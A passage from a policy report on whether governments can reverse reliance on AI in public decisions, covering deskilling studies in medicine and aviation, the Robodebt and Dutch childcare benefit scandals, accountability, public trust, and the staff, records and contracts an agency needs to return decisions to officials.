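Officials could instead decide a case before they see the AI's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports face-matching experiments in which people did much worse when the AI's prediction was wrong, and cites early evidence that deciding first reduces this effect. Deciding first would also keep officials in practice. But if a referee has to decide every appeal before reading the draft, the office loses most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

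### How quickly do experts lose a skill?

No study appears to have measured whether caseworkers, tax officials or judges make worse decisions without AI after a period of using it. LSE's *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, written by a group of public policy students, reports that central banks, regulators and government bodies have put much effort into training staff to use AI, but that few appear to monitor whether existing skills are declining. The best measurements come from medicine and aviation.

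During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced such software, and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

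*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795) before the software arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The review found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way.

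However, something other than AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might only have changed their habits. The researchers also did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so those examined without AI in the later period may have differed from those in the earlier one.

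According to The Hospitalist, the fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. Budzyń's team took this as a sign that even very skilled doctors are vulnerable, but a centre that has an unusually good three months will often do worse in the next three, whether or not it introduces AI.

Some doctors accept the result but object to calling it deskilling. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who can rely on a tool for one part of a task practise that part less and focus more on others, such as deciding what to do about a growth, and that this is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

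A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after doctors stop using the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

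| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. The Polish doctors had used AI on some days and not on others, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone.

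The Norwegian study is the most encouraging evidence on recovery, but it doesn't show that anyone recovered. The researchers never measured the doctors' unaided performance during the period when they used AI, so the doctors may have lost the skill and regained it, or never lost it. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software and may have paid it little attention. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, which makes a small decline hard to detect.

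Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots land by hand in a simulator. Recent flying practice predicted their precision better than total experience or time since flight school. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well, even though they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

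Casner's result is probably the most relevant to government, because deciding a benefit claim is mental work. It suggests that officials might keep the visible routines of the job, such as running a hearing, but lose some of the reasoning. An official's loss of skill should be less sudden and less dangerous than a pilot's or colonoscopist's, because they have to notice things in real time, while a referee can reread a file, look up the law or ask a colleague. The loss may also be harder to detect, because there is no agreed count of good rulings comparable to a hospital's count of adenomas.

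### Relearning is easier than learning

Skills fade when people don't use them. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur and colleagues combined results from 53 articles and found that the loss grew with time and was large after a year without practice. People lost mental skills and accuracy faster than physical skills and speed. Psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. A referee who decided appeals for ten years before the tool arrived would therefore probably need a refresher course rather than full training, though nobody has measured how long that course would have to be.

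The research on pilots suggests that regular practice works better than a single course. The US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. An agency could similarly have officials decide some cases without AI every week. Managers would then also see which officials needed more practice.

Officials may also have to unlearn errors they picked up from the system. In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified items with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. The errors did not become less frequent as people continued unaided, which suggests that they had adopted the AI's way of classifying.

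Something similar could happen in a benefits office. Referrals from the British advance-payments model were skewed towards claimants aged 35 and over. Staff who had worked on those referrals for years might keep suspecting older claimants after the model was withdrawn. Refresher training would need to include cases that the old system got wrong.

Newcomers who have only ever worked with AI have no earlier skill to recover. In a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot and others with a version designed to give hints. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored about 14 percentage points higher in practice than students who had no AI, but five points lower in an exam taken without it. The version that gave hints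 raised practice scores by 36 points but made no detectable difference to exam scores. The five-point fall is uncertain because it disappears under a stricter statistical test. The students also sat the exam only minutes after practising.

The gap between practice and exam is the more important result for an agency. A new referee might produce hundreds of sound rulings with the drafting tool and still be unable to write one alone. Good work over a long period, the usual evidence that a trainee has learned the job, would no longer be reliable evidence of that.

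Whether people come to rely on AI seems to depend partly on how it helps them. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* reports that chatbots helped people spot misinformation, but that regular use may have weakened their ability to do it alone. One of the researchers told MIT News that AI that gives answers is more likely to make people rely on it, while AI that asks questions teaches them better but takes more time and effort. The study lasted a month and used only about 50 news items.

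People can also learn well with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and doctors who had learned without it. Those trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, but the result is plausible because the software only marks areas on the screen and the trainee does everything else. A trainee official gets much less practice when a tool drafts the whole ruling.

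*The enrichment paradox* (2026) makes the most pessimistic claim about recovery. Its mathematical model predicts that a society that delegated a skill to AI for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. The paper presents this as a prediction to test, but it is hard to reconcile with the fact that new doctors and judges qualify within years today, as long as someone can teach them. The claim would be more believable for a skill that no living person had and nobody had written down.

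For most agencies, therefore, the important number is how many staff decided cases before the AI system arrived, because those staff can probably recover their judgement fairly quickly and then teach the others.

### Rebuilding a workforce

The skill of individual officials is of little use to a government once they have left. The US government's staff cuts of 2025 show that departures can far outnumber hires, although AI was not the main reason for the cuts. In November 2025, Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, said that about 317,000 employees had left the government that year and 68,000 had joined. The administration wanted a smaller workforce, so these figures don't show how fast it could have hired if it had tried.

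They also count people rather than skills. A new hire at the Social Security Administration takes a long time to become as skilled as an examiner with 20 years' experience. The agency announced in February 2025 that it would cut its staff from 57,000 to 50,000.

Rehiring former staff is quicker. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the General Services Administration had asked hundreds of employees who managed government workspaces to return, about seven months after pushing them out. People away for seven months probably remember the job well. After five years, many would have retired or found work they preferred, and some would not want to go back to an employer that had dismissed them.

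Governments have more experience of taking work back from contractors than from AI. *Privatization and Its Reverse* (Hefetz and Warner, 2004) linked surveys that American local governments had answered in 1992 and 1997, and found that they often brought services back in-house, even while contracting out others. In surveys of this kind, officials most often said they had done so because the quality was poor or the savings were too small. This suggests that a public body can sometimes rebuild what it has given up.

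Taking back an outsourced service is an imperfect comparison for taking decisions back from AI. When a city takes back its rubbish collection, it can often hire the contractor's workers, who know the routes. An agency that takes benefit decisions back from an AI system can't hire examiners from the supplier, which employs engineers instead. Competing suppliers can't provide examiners either if they all sell software. The closest parallel is taking a service back from a contractor that has automated the work.

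In later research, Hefetz and Warner also found that many local governments split a service between their own staff and contractors. This lets a government compare the two and keep some people who know how to do the work. An agency could divide its cases between officials and AI for the same reasons.

Comparing people who use AI with people who work alone can hide a decline in both. Heydari gives an example in which performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while performance without it falls from 80 to 70. The advantage of using AI grows from 10 points to 15, so a manager who looked only at the advantage would conclude that the AI was becoming more valuable and would have little reason to pay for training. An agency therefore needs to record how well its officials work before it introduces AI.

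Officials may also keep using AI after their agency withdraws the official tool. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved in AI and public services in Britain, mainly about support for children with special educational needs. Several said that council staff were using ChatGPT secretly or unsafely, in some cases with internal case notes. One said that a single council had more than 1,000 users a month. The interviews don't measure how common this is or whether anyone has lost skills. But if a council withdrew an approved system while its workload stayed the same, some staff would probably turn to an unapproved one, and the council would have less control than before.

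### Which skills does a government need to keep?

Some lost skills are not worth recovering. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, which warns about fading skills, notes that autopilots made flying safer, partly by sparing pilots the fatigue of continuous attention on long flights. Most benefits offices would gain nothing by teaching staff to calculate payments by hand. Keeping staff in practice takes time they could spend on claimants, and a slower or less accurate human process harms some claimants.

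Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues propose "governable dependence" as the goal: an organisation may rely on AI as long as it can observe that reliance, the reliance suits each person's role, and people keep or develop the abilities the role still requires. They add that worse performance without AI does not prove that anyone has lost a skill. An accountant without a spreadsheet is slower, but may understand accounts as well as ever. To show that AI caused a loss, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who had worked differently.

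The idea does not specify which abilities to keep, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues acknowledge. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, argues that people need some core literacy in whatever matters to their work because they must be able to account for their actions. The article's examples of skills to preserve are checking a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information.

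In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) asks what people would still need to learn if an AI carried out every task perfectly. They would still have to set the system's goals, give reasons for its decisions, challenge them, and refuse or redesign the arrangement if it became harmful. They would also need to take part in the shared work through which people develop such judgement. On this view, a caseworker can safely forget how to fill in a form but not how to explain why someone was refused. Not everyone needs every ability, as long as enough people in and around the agency have them.

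For a disability examiner, this might mean letting software search a 1,000-page file while the examiner decides what to make of an applicant with almost no medical records. But examiners may learn to make that decision by reading hundreds of ordinary files. The LSE students argue that the tasks AI handles most easily are often the ones through which junior staff build their judgement. If they are right, an agency that handed over all its routine work would eventually run out of people with that judgement. To prevent this, it would have to let trainees do some routine work by hand, even though the software is faster.

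The skills an agency needs also depend on what the government has promised. An agency that expects to replace a faulty AI system with another one needs people who can set the system's goals, test it and explain its decisions. If the agency has told the public that officials could take over the decisions, it also needs people who can read the files, weigh the evidence and write the rulings at a tolerable speed. The standard of governable dependence could allow these additional skills to lapse if officials' roles no longer required them, so an agency could meet it and still be unable to reverse its use of AI.

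## Can accountability and public trust be restored after AI has shaped the decisions?

An agency with enough skilled officials can make its next decisions without AI. It still has to answer for the decisions AI has already shaped and repair the harm they caused.

Suppose an unemployment office rejects a man's appeal in a ruling that an AI tool drafted and a referee signed. Three years later, the office discovers that the tool sometimes missed documents. Holding someone accountable for the rejection and correcting it requires five things.

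1. The man has to find out who decided. The referee signed the ruling, but a manager allowed only ten minutes to check each draft, a director bought the tool and a company built it.
2. He needs the reasons. The ruling gives some, but nothing in it reveals that the tool missed a letter from his employer.
3. Investigators need a record of what the tool read, which version was running and what the referee changed. They can't reconstruct this if the office kept only the signed ruling.
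4. A court, legislature or disciplinary body has to judge the people responsible and be able to impose consequences. It will struggle if nobody can show what each person knew.
5. The office has to repair the harm to this man and to everyone else whose documents the tool missed. For that, it needs a list of the affected cases.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly assign it to the AI. They also warn about "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a system they could not control. The referee could easily become one. Punishing the referee would give people someone to blame but leave the ten-minute limit in place.

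Australia and the Netherlands have both spent years trying to repair the harm from automated welfare systems, which suggests how long each of these steps can take.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's welfare agency used tax records to look for people it had overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes the method, known as income averaging. The agency spread a person's income for a longer period evenly across every fortnight and compared the result with what the person had reported.

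Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while claiming. Averaging spread her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she had reported nothing. If she couldn't explain the difference, the agency decided she owed a debt. It could then deduct money from her later benefits, take her tax refund or recover the money from her bank account.

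The government had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging, but it claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives a higher count of 526,000 people. The definitions may differ, but a gap of more than 90,000 suggests how hard it can be to establish who was affected by even a simple system.

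Ending the use of income averaging to raise debts was the quickest part of the reversal. In November 2019 the Australian government accepted Federal Court orders that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and said it would gather evidence such as payslips before raising new debts.

### The long repair

| Step | Date | Time since the scheme ended |
|---|---|---|
| Most refunds | Late 2020 | About 1 year |
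| First settlement payments | September 2022 | Nearly 3 years |
| Royal Commission's report | July 2023 | 3 years 8 months |
| Findings of corrupt conduct | March 2026 | 6 years 4 months |
| Court approval of a second settlement | June 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| Last individual payments (projected) | July 2028 | 8 years 8 months |

The first settlement, in 2021, was worth about A$112 million on top of the refunds. According to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*, the payments were similar to the interest people could have earned on the money they had paid back. They did little for someone who had lost a home or become ill.

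Under the second settlement, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million more. Up to A$60 million of this covers running the settlement scheme, and A$35 million goes to the company that helped fund the litigation. People who repaid money they did not owe can take A$1,750 without providing evidence. Others can receive A$1,000 if they show that a false debt harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed such an illness after someone close to them died, if a false debt contributed to the death.

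The Australian Government's *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says payments should begin before the end of 2026. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total cost of putting things right at about A$2.4 billion, most of it debts that the government cancelled or refunded. Ministers had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion.

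### What the records changed

The second settlement came about because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they agreed to the first settlement. The documents supported a much more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two claimants asked to reopen the case on that basis, and the government negotiated. Claimants stood to receive several times as much as under the first settlement.

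The government gave the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme more than 958,000 documents, and the commission heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Even so, the commission had so little direct evidence that it had to infer much of what happened from emails and briefing papers.

Some important records had never existed in a usable form. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and wrongly stated that the method of assessing income would not change. A department lawyer confirmed to the commission that officials sometimes left unfavourable legal advice in draft. The commission recommended that lawyers finish such advice within three months or record why they had not. It also called for standards on documenting important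 decisions and discussions.

None of these gaps came from the software. A perfect log of every calculation would have shown which debts relied on averaging, but not why ministers and officials went ahead with it.

### Who faced consequences

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It reconsidered after an inspector found that its head should have taken no part in the decision because of a close association with one of the six.

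In March 2026 the commission found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal. The other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, during a 2017 investigation. The commission cleared the other four. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence and a criminal court could not use key admissions from the investigation. An inquiry can therefore explain a failure quite fully without making it possible to punish anyone.

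Separately, the Australian Public Service Commission fined and demoted several public servants but dismissed nobody.

Official bodies also disagreed about the politicians. The Australian Government, in its response to the Royal Commission, held ministers of the previous government ultimately responsible. The Royal Commission had criticised Scott Morrison, the minister who backed the proposal and later became prime minister, for allowing Cabinet to be misled. The anti-corruption inquiry accepted that Morrison had relied on advice from officials, and Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this as a rejection of the earlier findings. Corruption is a narrower test than poor performance as a minister, so both bodies could be right. But when a minister relies on officials who keep their legal doubts out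 of the proposal, the public may not get a clear answer about who was to blame.

According to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026), the agency took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She later called the decision not to pursue criminal charges "grossly disappointing".

### What Australia changed afterwards

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies would have to explain in plain language when they use automation, offer a clear route to review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. The commission also recommended a public body with the power to audit these systems. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that it had promised only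 to consider the legal framework and the audit body. In March 2026, independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger rules on government automation in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on preparing budget proposals and responding to the Ombudsman. The Commission expects these changes to prevent a repeat of the corrupt conduct it found.

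Carney concludes that the reforms give individuals adequate ways to correct a wrong decision, but neglect harm that affects many people at once. During Robodebt, for example, a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases, but the government continued to use it. A person who appealed could win, but that did not help the next person who received the same kind of letter. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important welfare rulings, and that departments bring them to the attention of senior staff.

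### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether parents had met the conditions. From 2013 a risk model scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality could raise a parent's score. Officials applied the rules so strictly that a parent who could not account for a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this strict approach until 2019.

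In this case the model influenced whom officials investigated, but people demanded repayment and judges upheld those demands. Removing the model would have changed who came under suspicion without making the rules less harsh.

A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the result an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. This was an unusually strong political consequence, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won an election two months later and stayed in office. Prosecutors had already decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

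Access to records was again a problem. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo warning that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020. Parents who asked for their own files received pages that officials had largely blacked out. In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for redress for the parents.

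The government promised each wronged family at least €30,000 before it had worked out what most of them had lost. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, about twice the number of families usually counted as victims. Officials had to check each application and then assess any losses above the flat payment, often from incomplete files. The government first set aside about €500 million, but by 2023 it expected to spend more than €5 billion. Five years after the resignation, many parents were still waiting for a decision on their remaining losses.

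A flat payment partly solves the problem of missing records, because nobody has to prove the exact loss. But the same sum can be generous to a family that repaid a few hundred euros and far too small for one that lost its home. Compensating each family for its actual losses instead requires evidence that the government failed to keep.

The two countries' usual safeguards failed in similar ways. Carney notes that advance checks, tribunals and courts have all struggled with automated welfare decisions in several countries. Carney cites research in which Maarten Bouwmeester, who has studied the Dutch scandal, blames secrecy, complicated rules and appeals, too little legal aid, and political pressure to be strict with claimants.

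### Why complex systems would be harder to untangle

Robodebt used arithmetic that anyone could repeat on paper, and in the Netherlands officials made the damaging decisions. Neither case involved a language model. The delays came mostly from secrecy, legal disputes and the number of victims, and a government that used more advanced AI could face the same problems.

Errors made by more complex AI would be harder to find. One faulty rule had caused all the false debts in Australia, so officials could identify them by checking whether each debt relied on averaging. A drafting tool, however, might miss a document in one appeal, misread the law in another and handle a third correctly. If the supplier had since updated the model, rerunning the old cases might not reproduce the errors.

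Suppose the unemployment office has rejected 100,000 appeals with the tool's help, and a referee needs two hours to reconsider each one. Reconsidering them all would take 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 111 referees. If the office had logged which documents the tool read, it might find that the tool missed a document in only 5,000 cases, which six referees could reconsider within a year. But if the tool read every document and gave some of them too little weight, the office could not tell from the log which rulings were wrong.

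Repair schemes may also exclude people whom a system affected less directly. Some Australians answered a Robodebt letter with their real income details, and the agency used these to calculate a debt. They get nothing from the new settlement. This makes sense if they owed the money, but a scheme could similarly exclude people when AI only summarised their file or selected them for review, because the government can argue that an official made the decision on other evidence. Most people affected by the tools agencies now use may be in that position.

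*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why people may be unable to see how an AI system reached a result, which are that its calculations may be too complex to follow or that its maker may keep them secret. A court can sometimes order a company to disclose its methods, as in Idaho's home-care case, but disclosure won't help much if experts can't interpret the result.

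### Could AI make officials more accountable?

Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI need not weaken accountability, and that responsibility disappears only when people design the technology or the institution badly. It is also hard to know how human officials reach their decisions, yet large organisations have long used files, procedures and chains of command to hold them responsible. AI could strengthen these methods by keeping complete, searchable records automatically.

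They set three conditions for using AI in a public body:

- Clear and fair lines of human accountability must cover every decision that AI affects. The people in them need real discretion as well as something to lose.
- Staff must be able to verify that the system's output is correct and appropriate.
- The system must not stop the body from carrying out the law faithfully or from preserving the long-term capability of the state.

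Staff can meet the second condition without understanding how a model works internally. If a tool highlights where two documents disagree, an official can check by reading both. A drafting tool could link every sentence of a ruling to a page in the file and save the referee's changes. That would give the man in the opening example a better record than many human decisions leave.

Schmitz and Bryson admit that none of this happens automatically, and that someone could just as easily design a system that deletes its records. Verification is easiest where the documents make the answer plain, and much harder in a disability claim with almost no medical evidence. Reviewers also often miss errors even when they have the means to find them. A detailed log may show that a referee opened a draft for 40 seconds before signing it. This is useful evidence, but an agency might also use it to blame the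 referee for a workload that managers had set.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some advanced AI systems have effects that nobody can fully predict or trace to a single person, while the law still assumes that officials make government decisions. It proposes treating such systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, but doesn't claim that AI is conscious or should count as a person. If this argument is right, it may not be possible to trace every outcome to a responsible human, however carefully an agency designs its procedures.

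Schmitz and Bryson argue that responsibility must stay with humans because punishment can't reliably deter a machine. Its operators can change how it responds to penalties or erase its memory of them. A government can also make someone answerable for a result they neither caused nor foresaw. Britain's 1998 Act does something similar by allowing a computer to make decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Under such a rule, a claimant knows whom to ask for an explanation, even if no single person produced the error.

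Punishing individuals is harder. The new Robodebt claim was for misfeasance in public office, a serious abuse of official power. To prove it, claimants must show that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to those risks. The government settled, so no court decided whether the officials' conduct met this test. Robodebt used a simple formula, and claimants could point to legal advice and tribunal rulings against it. An official who relied on a model that nobody could fully explain might honestly not have known that its results were unlawful. Complex AI could therefore leave a government liable for compensation while making it harder to hold any individual responsible.

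### Trust and rightful authority

Trust, the expectation that a government will act well, is different from rightful authority. The Australian government had no lawful grounds for the debts it calculated by averaging people's income, but many recipients presumably paid because they assumed an official letter must be correct.

People can value a service and still question who has the right to run it. Social media companies, Abiri's example, made it far easier to publish and organise but faced growing anger over their power to decide what people see. Abiri argues that accurate decisions alone won't persuade people that an authority is rightful. People also look for rule-makers they can identify, reasons they can understand, and a fair chance to challenge the result.

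Wuttke and colleagues tested how the British public might react as governments use more AI. They analysed answers from 1,198 people recruited online, after excluding three who failed both attention checks. Each person read three descriptions of government work, covering tax returns, welfare claims and the risk assessments used in bail decisions. For each description, the researchers randomly assigned a version in which humans did the work or one of several in which AI did it. Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense that the public was losing control, each from 1 to 7.

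Participants who read only about the benefits of AI reported average trust of 3.71, compared with 3.21 among those who read about human officials. Their sense of lost control was also slightly higher, by 0.36 points. Participants who also read about a government that had become dependent on AI averaged 5.43 for lost control, compared with 4.14 among those who read about human officials, and they reported lower trust than that group. Texts about decisions that people could not understand or challenge had similar effects.

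The wording probably explains part of these differences. The human version of the tax text describes slow, tedious work with occasional mistakes, and one of the two questions about trust is whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", so a text about faster processing was almost certain to raise trust. In the text about dependency, the tax authority has dismissed many auditors, made systematic errors with self-employed people and lost the expertise to find the cause. Participants may have been reacting to the errors as much as to the difficulty of going back.

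The scenarios were hypothetical, and people answered immediately after reading them. No scenario described a government that had returned decisions to officials, so the experiment can't show whether trust would recover after a reversal. It does suggest that people care about dependency when someone points it out, and that a government could be highly trusted as long as nobody points it out.

A government can restore its rightful authority partly by stopping an unlawful practice, passing a proper law and returning the money, but it can't order people to trust it again. Abiri cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler which found that people are more willing to accept even an unfavourable decision when the authority explains it clearly and treats them with respect. For the man whose appeal failed, this would mean a letter admitting what the tool missed, a new decision by someone independent,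 and a change in how the office checks its drafts.

However, more trust is not always better. Distrust of Robodebt was justified, and complaints, press reports and lawsuits helped end the scheme. If the public regains confidence in an agency before the agency has found and repaid the people it wronged, officials will be under less pressure to do so.

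## What has to be kept in place for a return to human decisions?

An agency can return decisions to its officials only if it has staff who are still practised at making them, people able to train others, written procedures, usable records, the legal power to stop using the AI system, contracts that let it leave and take its data, reserve money, and a political body willing to act. It has to keep most of these in place while the system is working well, when they look least useful. Yao argues that refusing a system protects people only if they can do something afterwards. A right to opt out gives little protection if everyone who uses it faces long delays or worse service.

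### Staff in practice

Imagine a benefits office where 100 caseworkers decided 5,000 cases a week, or 50 each, before an AI system took over most of the work. The office kept some of them deciding cases by hand. A court now rules the system unlawful, and the office must switch it off at once. Each remaining caseworker can train two recruits over nine months (39 weeks), but decides only half as many cases meanwhile. Recruits decide no cases until their training ends, and nobody leaves.

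If the office kept 50 officers, it needs 50 recruits. Half of the officers train the recruits and decide 25 cases a week each, while the other half work at full speed. Together they decide 1,875 cases a week, and the backlog grows by 3,125. After nine months the office has 100 caseworkers again and a backlog of about 122,000 cases.

If the office kept only 20 officers, all of them have to train recruits, and the office decides only 500 cases a week. After nine months it has 60 officers, and 20 of them spend another nine months training the last 40 recruits, which brings the total to 100. If it kept only five, it needs three nine-month rounds of training, growing to 15 officers, then 45, then 100.

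| Officers kept | Time to full staffing | Backlog by then | Wait for a new claim | Extra officers needed to clear the backlog in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 months | 122,000 | 24 weeks | 47 |
| 20 | 18 months | 273,000 | 55 weeks | 105 |
| 5 | 27 months | 505,000 | 101 weeks | 194 |

A full staff of 100 can only keep up with new claims, so the backlog stays the same size until the office finds more people. The extra staff also need training, and the office may have no work for them once the backlog is cleared.

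The first few officers an office keeps do the most to limit the backlog. Increasing the number kept from five to 20 keeps about 15,000 cases out of the backlog for each additional officer, compared with about 5,000 when the number rises from 20 to 50. A small reserve is therefore much better than none, even if the office can't afford a large one.

A return to human decisions depends on officers still being able to decide cases themselves. Evidence from medicine and aviation suggests that someone who has spent five years approving AI drafts may need retraining first. An office that employs 50 caseworkers could have far fewer who can decide cases without it.

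### People able to train others

Some good caseworkers can't teach, and an office may lose its trainers before it loses its other staff. If only ten of the 50 officers in the example could train recruits, the office would need 27 months instead of nine to return to full staffing, and its backlog would reach about 200,000. An office with only 20 officers would return to full staffing sooner if all of them could teach.

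### Procedures and records

Experienced officers can remember much of the procedure, but recruits need it in writing. The old manual also goes out of date. If the law has changed three times since the AI system arrived, the current rules may exist only in the supplier's software. Officers would then have to work them out from the legislation, and two officers might treat identical claims differently.

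The office also needs case files that a person can read. If the system stored each claim only as a set of scores, caseworkers would have to ask claimants for their evidence again. Courts need records too. Abiri cites work by the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron on American agencies whose automated systems left records with too little detail for a judge to review.

Incomplete records can hide the need for a reversal. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, gives the example of a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its mistake becomes known if it recommends releasing someone who then commits a crime, but not if it recommends detaining someone who would have committed none. Similarly, when people wrongly refused benefits don't appeal, an office that counts only successful appeals as errors would underestimate how often its system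 is wrong.

### The power to stop, and somewhere to go

An agency needs legal power to stop using the system and to let officials decide instead. Without the power to stop, it may have to keep running a system it no longer trusts during a legal dispute. Arkansas lacked clear authority to let nurses decide, because federal officials would not approve a method based on nurses' discretion.

An agency's contracts have to let it leave at an acceptable price and require the supplier to return its data in a usable format and help during the change. Otherwise, the agency may have to pay for the old system and the staff replacing it at the same time. It may also face years in court, as Indiana did, or find that it can't read its own case history.

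The office needs money in reserve to pay for the overlap. If a caseworker costs £40,000 a year, the 50 recruits in the example cost £1.5 million before they decide any cases. If the office has to wait six months for that money, its 50 officers fall another 65,000 cases behind before the first recruit starts.

### Someone willing to act

An agency can have the staff, the law and the money it needs to return to human decisions and still keep using AI, because nobody with authority wants to admit a failure or explain a backlog. In a draft report for a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, Karanicolas argues that agencies should keep asking whether to retire a system as well as how to improve it. The US patent office did this with a pilot system called Sigma, which made work more efficient only for users with a background in computer science, and the office never deployed it.

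Risk assessments often don't lead agencies to rule out AI for a task. According to Karanicolas, they are poorly suited to that decision because they mostly set out the steps that would allow a project to go ahead. He also says it is difficult to choose who should have the power to stop a system, because a body outside the executive can resist pressure to cut costs but usually can't give agencies orders, while a body inside it can give orders but is less independent.

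A reversal takes more work the longer it is delayed. In the example, each year of waiting adds 260,000 decisions that the office may later have to reopen. Karanicolas similarly argues that if an enforcement agency waits for the Supreme Court to find its system unreliable, the ruling may cast doubt on years of earlier cases.

### Rules that require a reviewer or a way to stop

Most current rules deal with human oversight or with stopping the system. They say much less about who does the work afterwards.

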